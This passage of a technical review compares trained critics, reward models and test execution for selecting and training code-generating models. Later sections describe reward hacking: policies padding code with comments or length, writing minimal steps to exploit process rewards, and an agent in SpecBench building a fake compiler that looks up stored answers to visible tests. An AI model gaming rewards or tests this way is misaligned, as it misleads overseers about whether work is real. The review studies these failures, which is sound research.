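| Sandbox runs allowed | ExecuCritic | GRPO on test results, no critic | Running the candidates, no critic | Trained critic, ranking only | Self-Refine | Prompted reviewers |
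| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| 8 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 41.2 |
| 16 | 48.5 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| 24 | 48.7 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 43.2 | 42.2 | 41.8 |

With two runs, ExecuCritic scores higher than any other method does with 24, but its policy was also trained differently, so this doesn't show what ranking alone contributes. A fairer comparison is between the trained critic that only ranks and running the candidates without a critic, because neither policy had reinforcement learning. Ranking with a critic was ahead by 0.6 points at two runs but behind at every larger number of runs, by 2.2 points at 24. This comparison still gives the critic an advantage, because its policy had supervised training on code tasks and the other had none. For a given policy, ranking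 therefore seems to help mainly when the system can do very few runs.

On short programs, a critic can be slower than the tests it is meant to replace. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts et al., 2025) compared the accuracy and speed of several ways to choose among 64 programs for each CodeContests problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic ran on one GPU, and the tests ran on a 64-core machine that costs about the same to rent.

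| Selection method | Chosen program correct (%) | Programs checked per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common program | 2.55 | 64,778 |
| Critic alone | 6.34 | 22.5 |
| One test, then most common survivor | 15.72 | 131.7 |
| Ten tests, then most common survivor | 17.12 | 120.9 |
| Ten tests, then critic | 18.06 | 65.8 |
| Full test suite | 20.69 | 2.95 |

Running a single test was nearly six times as fast as using the critic and more than twice as accurate. Adding the critic after ten tests raised accuracy by about one point but nearly halved the speed. Ten tests followed by the critic still came within three points of the full suite's accuracy and ran 22 times as fast.

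The critic's mistakes explain why a few tests help so much. It often gave high scores to programs with small errors that barely change the text, such as using `/` instead of `//` in Python, which gives a fraction where the program needs a whole number. This error appeared in 2.9% of all the programs and 3.4% of the critic's top 16, so the critic didn't penalise it. A test that depends on the affected value catches the error.

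Orlanski and colleagues also take the average rank of the programs removed by tests, 65 out of 128, as evidence that the critic overrated them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ten tests removed at least 90% of the CodeContests programs, and the average rank of such a large majority has to be near the middle.

These results favour running quick tests first and then using the critic on the programs that pass, which is the reverse of ExecuCritic's order. The better order depends on how long the first test takes. In a repository, one test may require starting a container and installing dependencies, so it can take almost as long as the full suite. Orlanski and colleagues studied only single-file Python programs.

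### When there are no tests to run

If a problem comes without tests, a model can write some. CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, then picks the program that passes the most tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares CURE with the paper's own reward model, also called CodeScaler, which scores each program without running it. Both methods chose among eight programs for each of 467 Codeforces problems, and CURE wrote eight tests per problem. The times below are for one A100 GPU.

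| Step | CURE (seconds) | CodeScaler (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing tests | 979.3 | – |
| Running programs | 516.7 | – |
| Scoring programs | – | 146.1 |
| Average per problem | 3.20 | 0.31 |

CodeScaler was about ten times as fast as CURE, and Zhu and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable on four benchmarks. CURE spent two-thirds of its time writing tests. If good tests already existed, running them would take 1.1 seconds per problem, and CodeScaler would be only 3.5 times as fast.

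The comparison also leaves out the time the policy takes to write the eight programs, which is the same for both methods. If that took ten seconds, a user would wait 13.2 seconds with CURE and 10.3 seconds with CodeScaler, or 22% less.

Faster ways of selecting programs can be less accurate. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) found that tests written by the strongest language models outperformed scores from dedicated reward models on most measures. At around 32 billion parameters, tests written by a standard code model were about as good as the best reward model at picking the top program on one benchmark and better on another, but they were worse at ranking the incorrect programs.

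### Deciding how many programs to write and test

A system that follows a fixed rule, such as writing eight programs and testing three, does unnecessary work on easy problems and stops too soon on hard ones. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) work out when a system should test a program and when it should write another.

Let c be the cost of writing and scoring one program, v the cost of testing it, and h(r) the chance that a program with score r passes. If the system knew h and how often each score occurs, the cheapest policy would be to test a program only if h(r) exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

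v · E[ max(h(r) − τ, 0) ] = c · τ.

The expected time to find a correct program is then v/τ. Suppose 10% of programs get a high score and pass half the time, while the other 90% get a low score and pass 2% of the time. Writing a program takes 1 unit of time and testing it takes 10. The threshold is 0.25, so the system should test only the high-scoring programs, which takes an expected 40 units, compared with about 162 for testing everything. Skipping low-scoring programs is harmful when tests are fast enough. If a test took only 0.1 units, the threshold would fall below 0.02, and testing everything would take about 16 units instead of 20.

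Nobody knows h in advance, and it differs between problems. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, therefore works in rounds. Each round writes a batch of new programs, ranks all the untested ones and tests the best, stopping as soon as one passes. The budget grows from round to round, so easy problems can finish while it is still small. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected resource use is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy, and it should be far lower in practice.

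Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on 83 LiveCodeBench problems, using CodeScaler's scores, with a cost of 1 for writing a program and 10 for testing it:

| Method | Programs written | Programs tested | Average cost | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest choice, known only in hindsight | 92 | 9 | 180 | 100% |
| ADAP | 140 | 61 | 748 | 100% |
| Fixed numbers, same cost as ADAP | 426 | 32 | 746 | 88% |
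| Fixed numbers that always succeed | 473 | 332 | 3,788 | 100% |

A fixed rule that solved every problem used five times as much computation as ADAP. In the hindsight row, even the successful choice that used the least computation had to test nine programs on average, which shows a limit of the critic. The experiment left out every problem for which the policy never wrote a correct program. ADAP would never stop on such a problem, so a real system also needs a limit on computation.

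### Critics that write feedback

If every candidate program fails, ranking them doesn't help the policy write a better one, but a written critique might. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to comment on a draft program while the policy, Qwen3-Coder-30B, stays fixed. The critic starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write mathematical proofs in the proof language Lean by breaking them into smaller goals. For each draft, the critic lists the goals the program must meet, explains where the draft falls short and gives a checklist of edge cases. This critique is ordinary text, not a formal proof that the program is correct. The policy then uses it to revise the draft.

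One task was to count the three-digit even numbers that a set of digits can form. The draft counted 022 as valid. SCOPE's critique was that the first digit can't be zero, and the policy could fix this error with a small change.

The critic first learned the format from 528 examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. GRPO then trained it on a weighted sum of two rewards:

R = w₁ · R_dense + w₂ · R_sparse.

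The dense reward measures how closely the critique resembles DeepSeek-V3's critique of the same draft, and adds a quality score from GPT-5.2. The sparse reward is the change in the program's test score after the policy revises it, with partial credit for passing more tests and a small deduction for crashes. If a draft passes four of ten tests and the revision passes seven, the sparse reward is about +0.3. A well-written critique that leaves the test score unchanged gets a sparse reward of zero.

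The terms "dense" and "sparse" can be misleading. SCOPE's dense reward is a single number for a whole critique, so it doesn't distinguish between positions in the program or even in the critique. The sparse reward can take many values and may well differ between critiques of the same draft. More importantly, only the sparse reward depends on whether the critique helped.

The table gives the number of tasks solved. Self-Refine and Reflexion use Qwen3-8B to write feedback for the same policy, and Reflexion's feedback model also receives the failed tests and error messages.

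| Method | LiveCodeBench V6 (175 tasks) | BigCodeBench Hard (148 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 36 (20.6%) | 51 (34.5%) |
| Self-Refine | 58 (33.1%) | – |
| Reflexion | 64 (36.6%) | 54 (36.5%) |
| SCOPE, untrained critic | 64 (36.6%) | – |
| SCOPE, supervised training only | 62 (35.4%) | 62 (41.9%) |
| SCOPE, full training | 69 (39.4%) | 63 (42.6%) |

SCOPE solved 33 more LiveCodeBench tasks than the policy alone. With an untrained critic the gain was 28, so training added five. On BigCodeBench, the reinforcement learning stage added only one. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a critic on either reward alone, so the results don't show whether both rewards are needed. The comparison with Reflexion changes both the method and the feedback model, so some of SCOPE's lead may come from its starting model.

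Feedback can also make a program worse. On BigCodeBench, SCOPE solved 19 tasks that the policy alone had failed, but failed seven that the policy had solved. Some of those seven failures may be due to variation between runs, but in others a revision may have broken a correct draft. A system that revises its programs should therefore keep the original and test both versions.

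## Training on critic scores with no test runs

If a critic can choose good programs without running them, it might also replace the tests during training. The best evidence for this comes from CodeScaler, the reward model from the previous section. Policies trained on its scores alone did better than policies trained on test results. This is surprising because CodeScaler itself learned from test results. One possible explanation is that the tests are often wrong.

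### How often the tests are wrong

A test suite can reject a correct program (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 repair tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description doesn't specify. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that isn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a number-theory function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

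The audit looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, those 82 flawed tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, are broken.

Training sets are usually checked less than benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training agents. Two language models flagged each test requirement that might reject a correct fix, wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative that at least one of the models judged reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts,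 and for 33 of them both agreed that neither the description nor the repository specified the detail. The audit also found that at least 26.1% of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests broke something that had worked before.

Such errors affect training. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added the requested warning message, but only the two that reproduced the original developers' wording passed, so GRPO rewarded the wording. Zhang and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than one trained on the original tasks, averaged over three runs.

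On short exercises, better tests may make less difference. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, rewarding it with either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set of about a hundred. The larger set improved held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Yet of the 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the larger set, about 48% had confirmed bugs. Such mistaken rewards don't average out over repeated attempts, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

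Synthetic problems, which a language model writes, also lack a trusted solution to check the tests against. For the rStarCoder dataset, a model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the developers accept the outputs that most of the solutions produce. Solutions tend to disagree on hard inputs, so these often drop out of the tests. Zhu and colleagues, who built CodeScaler, give an example in which the input n can be as large as 30 but the tests stop at 9, so a program whose running time grows exponentially with n passes them all.

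Adding tests can cause a test suite to reject correct solutions. In one problem from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. *CodeContests+* (2025) measures both how many correct solutions a test suite accepts and how many incorrect ones it rejects. It reports that the original CodeContests contains many incorrect tests.

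### DeepSeek's two decisions

The Chinese company DeepSeek has taken both positions on this question. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had tests for every coding problem, but only a few for some. They argued that "directly using 0-1 feedback from the compiler may be noisy and sub-optimal", so they trained a reward model on the pass-or-fail results and used its scores in GRPO. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, training on these scores clearly outperformed training on the raw results. Both sets are private, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

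In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* gave the opposite advice for reasoning tasks, including code, on the grounds that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It also noted that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

Both arguments can be right, because weak tests are a problem from the first update, while a policy needs time to find and exploit a critic's errors. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained purely by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek still used reward models for qualities that no test can measure, such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training.

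### AceCoder's invented tests

*AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang et al., 2025) trained a critic on problems that came without tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem in a standard form and wrote about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote a solution to each problem. The researchers deleted every test that this solution failed, then dropped problems with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 problems with about 16 tests each.

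The filter depends on the stronger model being right. If its solution mishandles an empty list, for example, the filter deletes a correct test for empty lists and keeps any test that expects the same wrong output.

The critic, AceCodeRM-7B, was trained on pairs of programs for the same problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct generated 16 programs per problem. Two of them formed a pair if one passed more than 80% of the tests and the other passed at least one test but had a pass rate more than 40 percentage points lower. The better program in a pair could therefore still fail some tests.

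The critic trains on these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss as ReCode's critic, −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻). If the better program scores 3 and the worse one 1, the critic gives the correct order a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three policies, using either the critic's score or a binary reward from the same invented tests. The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores, in per cent:

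| Starting model | Before training | Critic's score | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

Training on test results worked better than training on the critic's scores for two of the three models. The gap was largest for the base model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Training it on the critic's scores lowered four of its nine benchmark results, and Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking.

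### How CodeScaler works

CodeScaler also learns from pairs, but its programs come from an earlier reinforcement learning run:

1. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and ordinary test rewards for 250 updates. The problems came from DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with at least five tests each, whose official solutions pass every test.
2. They discarded the programs from the first 100 updates. From the rest, they paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, always for the same problem. This gave 52,574 pairs.
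3. They added pairs, about 30% of the total, in which the worse program is a solution to a different problem. This teaches the critic to penalise tidy code that solves the wrong task.
4. They fine-tuned an existing general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. They trained new policies with GRPO, using the fixed critic's scores and running no programs.

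In the last step, a syntax check comes before the critic. An answer must contain exactly one block of code, and that code must parse. If z is the critic's raw score, the reward is

R = ln(1 + eᶻ) if the code is valid, and 0 otherwise.

The formula is needed because raw scores can be negative. If valid code with a score of −3 kept that score and invalid code received 0, the policy would get a higher reward for writing code that doesn't parse. The formula turns −3 into 0.05 and leaves a score of 8 almost unchanged, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code. But the check doesn't run the code, so a program that crashes on its first line can still get a high reward.

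### CodeScaler against the tests

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler with a binary test reward on three sets of training problems, including the synthetic sets KodCode and rStarCoder. Before training, average accuracy across LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces was 24.96% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31.79% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Training problems | Model | Tests | CodeScaler | Difference |
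| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.01 | 38.56 | +1.55 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.12 | 43.35 | +4.23 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.54 | 35.26 | +1.72 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.73 | 39.44 | +1.71 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.43 | 36.07 | +0.64 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.42 | 40.60 | +2.18 |

CodeScaler had the higher average in all six comparisons and the higher score in 21 of the 24 individual benchmark results. The three exceptions were MBPP with the 8B model (0.11 points lower after training on DeepCoder and 2.72 lower after training on rStarCoder) and CodeContests with the 14B model (0.63 points lower after training on rStarCoder). The table has no repeated runs, so the consistency across results is more convincing than any single difference.

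The largest gain, 4.23 points, may partly reflect a weak baseline. Training on DeepCoder's tests improved the 8B model by 12.1 points but the 14B model by 7.3. The 14B model scored 75.45% on MBPP after training on DeepCoder's tests, lower than the 78.39% it scored after training on KodCode's supposedly inferior tests.

Other reward models did worse than the tests on the same DeepCoder problems:

| Reward | 8B | 14B |
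| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.33 | 35.08 |

These results fit the earlier ones, in which AceCodeRM-7B did slightly worse than a binary reward in the VeRPO experiments and SWE-RM alone worked about as well as the tests as a reward. Whether a model can be trained successfully on critic scores alone therefore depends on the critic.

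### What made the difference

The Skywork model in the table had neither the syntax check nor the special treatment of invalid code. Adding both raised its 8B average from 29.33% to 32.00%. Fine-tuning it on the 52,574 pairs, which turns it into CodeScaler, added another 6.6 points, so most of the improvement came from the pairs.

The pairs also gave CodeScaler an advantage over AceCodeRM-7B. They came from Qwen3-8B-Base's attempts at DeepCoder problems, and in the 8B comparison, the same model is trained on the same problems. AceCodeRM-7B was trained on a different model's programs for different problems.

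AceCoder's looser standard for a good program probably matters less. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CodeScaler that counted any program passing more than 70% of the tests as good. With this version, the 8B policy's average fell from 38.56% to 37.94%, still above the 37.01% it reached with test execution as the reward. Its scores rose on CodeContests and Codeforces but fell by nearly five points on MBPP.

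The quality of the original tests mattered more. Zhu and colleagues built another critic from a run on KodCode, whose tests come from a language model, and used both critics to train the 8B model on rStarCoder:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Critic built from DeepCoder results | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
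| Critic built from KodCode results | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |

The critic built from KodCode results did worse than rStarCoder's tests on two of the three benchmarks. A critic trained on weaker tests can therefore lose its advantage.

### Training on problems without tests

A critic is most useful where no tests exist. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to the 24,000 from DeepCoder, and trained the 8B model on all 44,000, using CodeScaler's scores as the reward. The model's average rose from 24.96% before training to 39.60%.

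Most of that gain came from training on the DeepCoder problems, which alone had brought CodeScaler to 38.56%. The extra 20,000 problems added about one point. The Codeforces score rose by 2.6 points, while the CodeContests score fell slightly. This run also has no baseline that uses tests. Researchers could have built one by having a language model write tests for the new problems, as AceCoder did.

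The run also shows that CodeScaler moves execution to an earlier stage instead of removing it. Its labels came from a full reinforcement learning run with tests. With eight attempts at each of 128 problems per update, 250 updates require testing about 256,000 programs. The critic can be reused, though. After that one run, Zhu and colleagues used it for policies of two sizes and for problems outside its training data.

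### How a critic could beat its own training data

One explanation is that the critic averages out errors in the tests. Suppose many programs mishandle empty lists, and the tests catch this in 90% of problems. A critic trained on all the problems will tend to give such programs low scores, even on the 10% whose tests miss the mistake. This works only if the tests' errors vary from problem to problem. If every test suite leaves out large inputs, the critic will learn to score slow programs as correct.

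CodeScaler's results offer little support for smoothing as the main cause. If smoothing were the main cause, the critic's lead should be largest on the synthetic problems, where the tests are weakest. For the 14B model, the lead was largest on DeepCoder, which has the most reliable tests, and for the 8B model it was nearly the same on DeepCoder and KodCode. The critic may be more accurate on the problems it learned from, which would hide some of the effect of smoothing. Better tests also made little difference in Zhang's MBPP experiment, although they may matter more for larger models and harder problems.

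Another explanation is that the critic ranks programs with the same test result. When all eight attempts fail, a binary reward gives no update, but CodeScaler almost always gives them different scores, so the model still gets one. These extra updates may not help, though. Li and colleagues found that using the pass rate as the reward, which also separates failed programs, didn't raise final accuracy. Apart from the mismatched pairs, CodeScaler learned only from pairs of one passing and one failing program, so nothing in its training directly taught it which of two failures is closer to correct. Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.879 on programs from a training run, but this too compares only passing programs with failing ones.

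The critic may also carry over information from the first run. If that run eventually solved a hard problem, the critic was trained on the solution and can give higher scores to programs that resemble it. Those scores then guide a new policy on that problem before it has solved it. CodeScaler's policy therefore benefited from two runs, while the baseline learned from only one.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same policy on the same problems with different rewards:

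| Reward | What an improvement over ordinary test results would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Test results, for twice as many updates | The critic's lead comes from the extra run |
| Stronger, audited tests | Errors in the original tests hold the policy back |
| Critic's score, rounded to pass or fail | The critic corrects errors in the tests |
| Test results, with the critic's score only if all attempts get the same result | Ranking equal results helps |

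Rounding the score removes the ranking among failures but keeps any corrections the critic makes. The last row does nearly the reverse, although a faulty test may fail a whole group, and the critic could then still be correcting an error. A second version of the experiment should build the critic from problems that the policy doesn't train on, to remove the critic's memory of earlier solutions. Each reward would need several runs, because a difference of 1.5 points could otherwise be luck. The final evaluation should also use audited tests, or a policy that learned to write correct programs might get no credit for it.

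### Training costs

Replacing tests with a critic saves sandbox time but requires a second model. The doubled training time that Ouyang and colleagues measured for left-to-right models didn't occur with their two diffusion models. Training times for the diffusion models differed by less than 10% between types of reward, because generating the programs took most of the time. Some of the doubling for left-to-right models came from longer answers, since the choice of reward changes how much these models write, and a critic wouldn't necessarily prevent that part of the increase.

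CodeScaler's timings from the previous section give a rough idea of how long scoring takes per update. The critic takes 0.04 seconds per program, and running eight tests takes 0.14 seconds. For an update with 1,024 programs, that is about 40 seconds for the critic and 142 seconds for the tests. But tests mostly need ordinary processors, which are cheaper than GPUs and easy to run in parallel. With ten times as many processes, the tests could finish in about 14 seconds.

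The critic also takes up GPU memory: 8 billion parameters at two bytes each need 16 gigabytes, plus working space. A value function of the same size would need much more, because a fixed critic requires no memory for its own training. Smaller critics use less memory. With a 4-billion-parameter critic, CodeScaler trained the 8B policy to 37.20%, about the same as training on test results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, the policy reached 35.40%.

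Building the critic can take more compute than any other step. Zeng and colleagues generated and tested 16 programs for each problem, then trained AceCodeRM-7B for 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Training a policy took six hours on eight faster H100 GPUs, or 48 GPU-hours. For a single policy, using the tests directly would have taken less compute. The comparisons above used CodeScaler in seven policy runs, which spread out the compute needed to build it.

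A critic should save more computation on repository tasks, where one test run can take minutes. It may not save much waiting time, though, if the tests run while the agent keeps working, as in SWE-MILE. The critic also has to read a much longer input, as SWE-RM does, so each score takes more computation.

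## How a model in training exploits a critic

A policy trained on a critic's scores can raise them by writing better programs or by writing programs that the critic overrates. Raising the reward without improving the programs is called reward hacking. A critic that looks accurate before training can still be exploited this way, because selection and training both favour the programs it overrates.

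### Why optimisation finds the errors

When correct programs are rare, a critic that makes few mistakes can still approve more wrong programs than correct ones. If only one of 100 programs is correct and the critic wrongly approves 5% of the others, it approves about five wrong programs and at most one correct one.

Generating more programs can make this worse. Suppose a critic scores three kinds of program like this:

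| Kind of program | Share of the policy's output | Critic's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10% | 0.80 |
| Incorrect, with a low score | 89.5% | 0.20 |
| Incorrect, but overrated | 0.5% | 0.95 |

This critic scores correct programs above nearly all incorrect ones, so its AUC is 0.994. Best-of-N succeeds if the N programs include at least one correct program and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.995ᴺ − 0.895ᴺ.

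| Programs generated | Chance that the selected one is correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 55% |
| 32 | 82% |
| 128 | 53% |
| 512 | 8% |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction once. Developers can therefore estimate the best N from a sample of programs that have both critic scores and test results.

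They can also select less greedily, choosing program i with probability proportional to exp(λ · sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score and a smaller λ makes the choice more random. In a simulation with text responses, Khalaf and colleagues made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave around 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring candidate.

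Training has a similar turning point. If the policy maximises the critic's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original policy π₀, the ideal result is

new probability of program y ∝ π₀(y) · exp(λ · s(y)),

where a weaker penalty means a larger λ. With the three kinds of program above, correct programs make up 80% of the output at λ = 10, 50% at λ = 20 and only 5% at λ = 40.

Training also changes what the policy writes. A kind of program that the original policy almost never wrote can become common, so a check of the critic before training may include no examples of it.

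### How far a critic can guide a policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern on general text. They used one fixed reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the fixed model's score rose and then fell. This overoptimisation occurred with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't measurably improve its true score at a given distance from that point.

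Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. They derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward, which is roughly

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation.

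Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it by only 29%. The derivation makes the large simplification that each response's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve, but the formula closely fitted experiments on real responses. Aouad and colleagues collected all their data from the original policy. In a long training run, a critic may benefit more from new programs from the current policy than from many extra old ones.

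### Padding with lines and comments

Dai and colleagues averaged their critic's line scores to discourage padding. If they had summed the scores, a program with ten lines at 0.6 each would get a reward of 6, and one with forty lines at 0.5 each would get 20. Averaging gives the shorter program the higher reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

Dai and colleagues gave comments a neutral label of 0, but a model still has some incentive to add them, because they are easier to write than correct code and can raise its average score. Suppose a failed program has five lines of code, each scored −0.6. Adding five comments scored 0 raises the average to −0.3, and adding fifteen raises it to −0.15. This follows from the arithmetic, and Dai and colleagues don't report that their policy did it. Comments would lower a positive average, so the incentive exists only for code whose average score is negative. Averaging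 over only the lines of code would remove it.

Averaging also failed to prevent padding in *ScalePRM* (2025), where the reward gave 40% of the weight to the average score of the reasoning steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training.

The way a system combines step scores affects which exploit pays:

| Combination | A way to raise the reward without better work |
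| --- | --- |
| Sum | Add steps with positive scores |
| Average | Dilute a bad step with harmless ones |
| Minimum | Write very few steps, each too simple to be wrong |
| Last score only | Write whatever raises the score at the end |

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found two exploits when they trained policies on mathematics problems using only process reward models. With a critic that used the last step's score, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With one that used the lowest step score, it avoided errors by writing very little. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from a difficult competition, so its accuracy was probably low to begin with.

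A policy can also lose ability it had. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on a process reward model had fallen to 2.4% on a set of olympiad problems by update 1,000. On harder problems, its answers were two to three times as long as before and drifted off topic.

It is hard to predict which exploit will appear. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two critics that differ only in how they were trained. One led the policy to give trivial answers, and the other led it, much later in training, to write a single step and stop. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to add or drop steps, because its bonuses add up to the same total for every program, but it can't correct a critic that scores finished programs wrongly.

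### Broken code and runaway length

Training on 44,000 problems worked well with CodeScaler but failed with two other critics. When Zhu and colleagues used the general-purpose Skywork reward model, the policy's answers became extremely long and the critic's scores dropped rapidly. The best version before this collapse averaged 30.98% on the four benchmarks, compared with 39.60% for the CodeScaler run. Training with AceCodeRM-7B did not collapse, but performance declined throughout, and the average was 32.43%.

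The Skywork collapse differs from ordinary reward hacking because the reward fell. Zhu and colleagues limited answers to 16,384 tokens, and an answer cut off at that point may contain no finished program. Truncation might explain the falling scores, but not why the answers grew longer.

Critics that read code without running it can also miss broken syntax. A missing bracket can stop a program from running, so any test will catch it. But in the text it is one missing token among hundreds, and the rest may look exactly like a correct solution. A critic trained on few such programs has had little chance to learn that this small difference makes the program fail. Zhu and colleagues added CodeScaler's syntax check to address this risk. With the check in place, the share of invalid answers fell from a peak of 30–37% early in training to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for the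 14-billion-parameter one.

The check doesn't help with valid code that the critic overrates. Zhu and colleagues looked at 347 groups of attempts in which CodeScaler gave its highest score to an incorrect program. These programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups, and the reasoning before them was 38% longer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the critic relies partly on length. Another explanation is that hard problems need longer programs and also lead to more errors, so comparing programs written for the same problem would be more convincing.

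One example compares programs for the same problem, counting the swaps needed to move all the black balls to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97. An incorrect program of 661 characters, which moved the black balls to the left, scored 7.53. If such cases are common, a policy can raise its score by writing longer programs.

Zhu and colleagues saw no sign of the policy exploiting the critic when they extended one CodeScaler run on the original 24,000 problems from 250 to 650 updates. They checked the policy every 50 updates, and both the critic's score and pass@1 rose steadily. This is good evidence that a critic can remain useful for hundreds of updates, but weaker evidence about a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which was 16 times as long.

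### Exploiting the tests

Policies exploit tests too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

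In one run, an agent wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the fake one because its visible score was higher. Selecting programs by a critic's score has the same problem.

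Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although it could also be an ordinary failure to build a difficult system.

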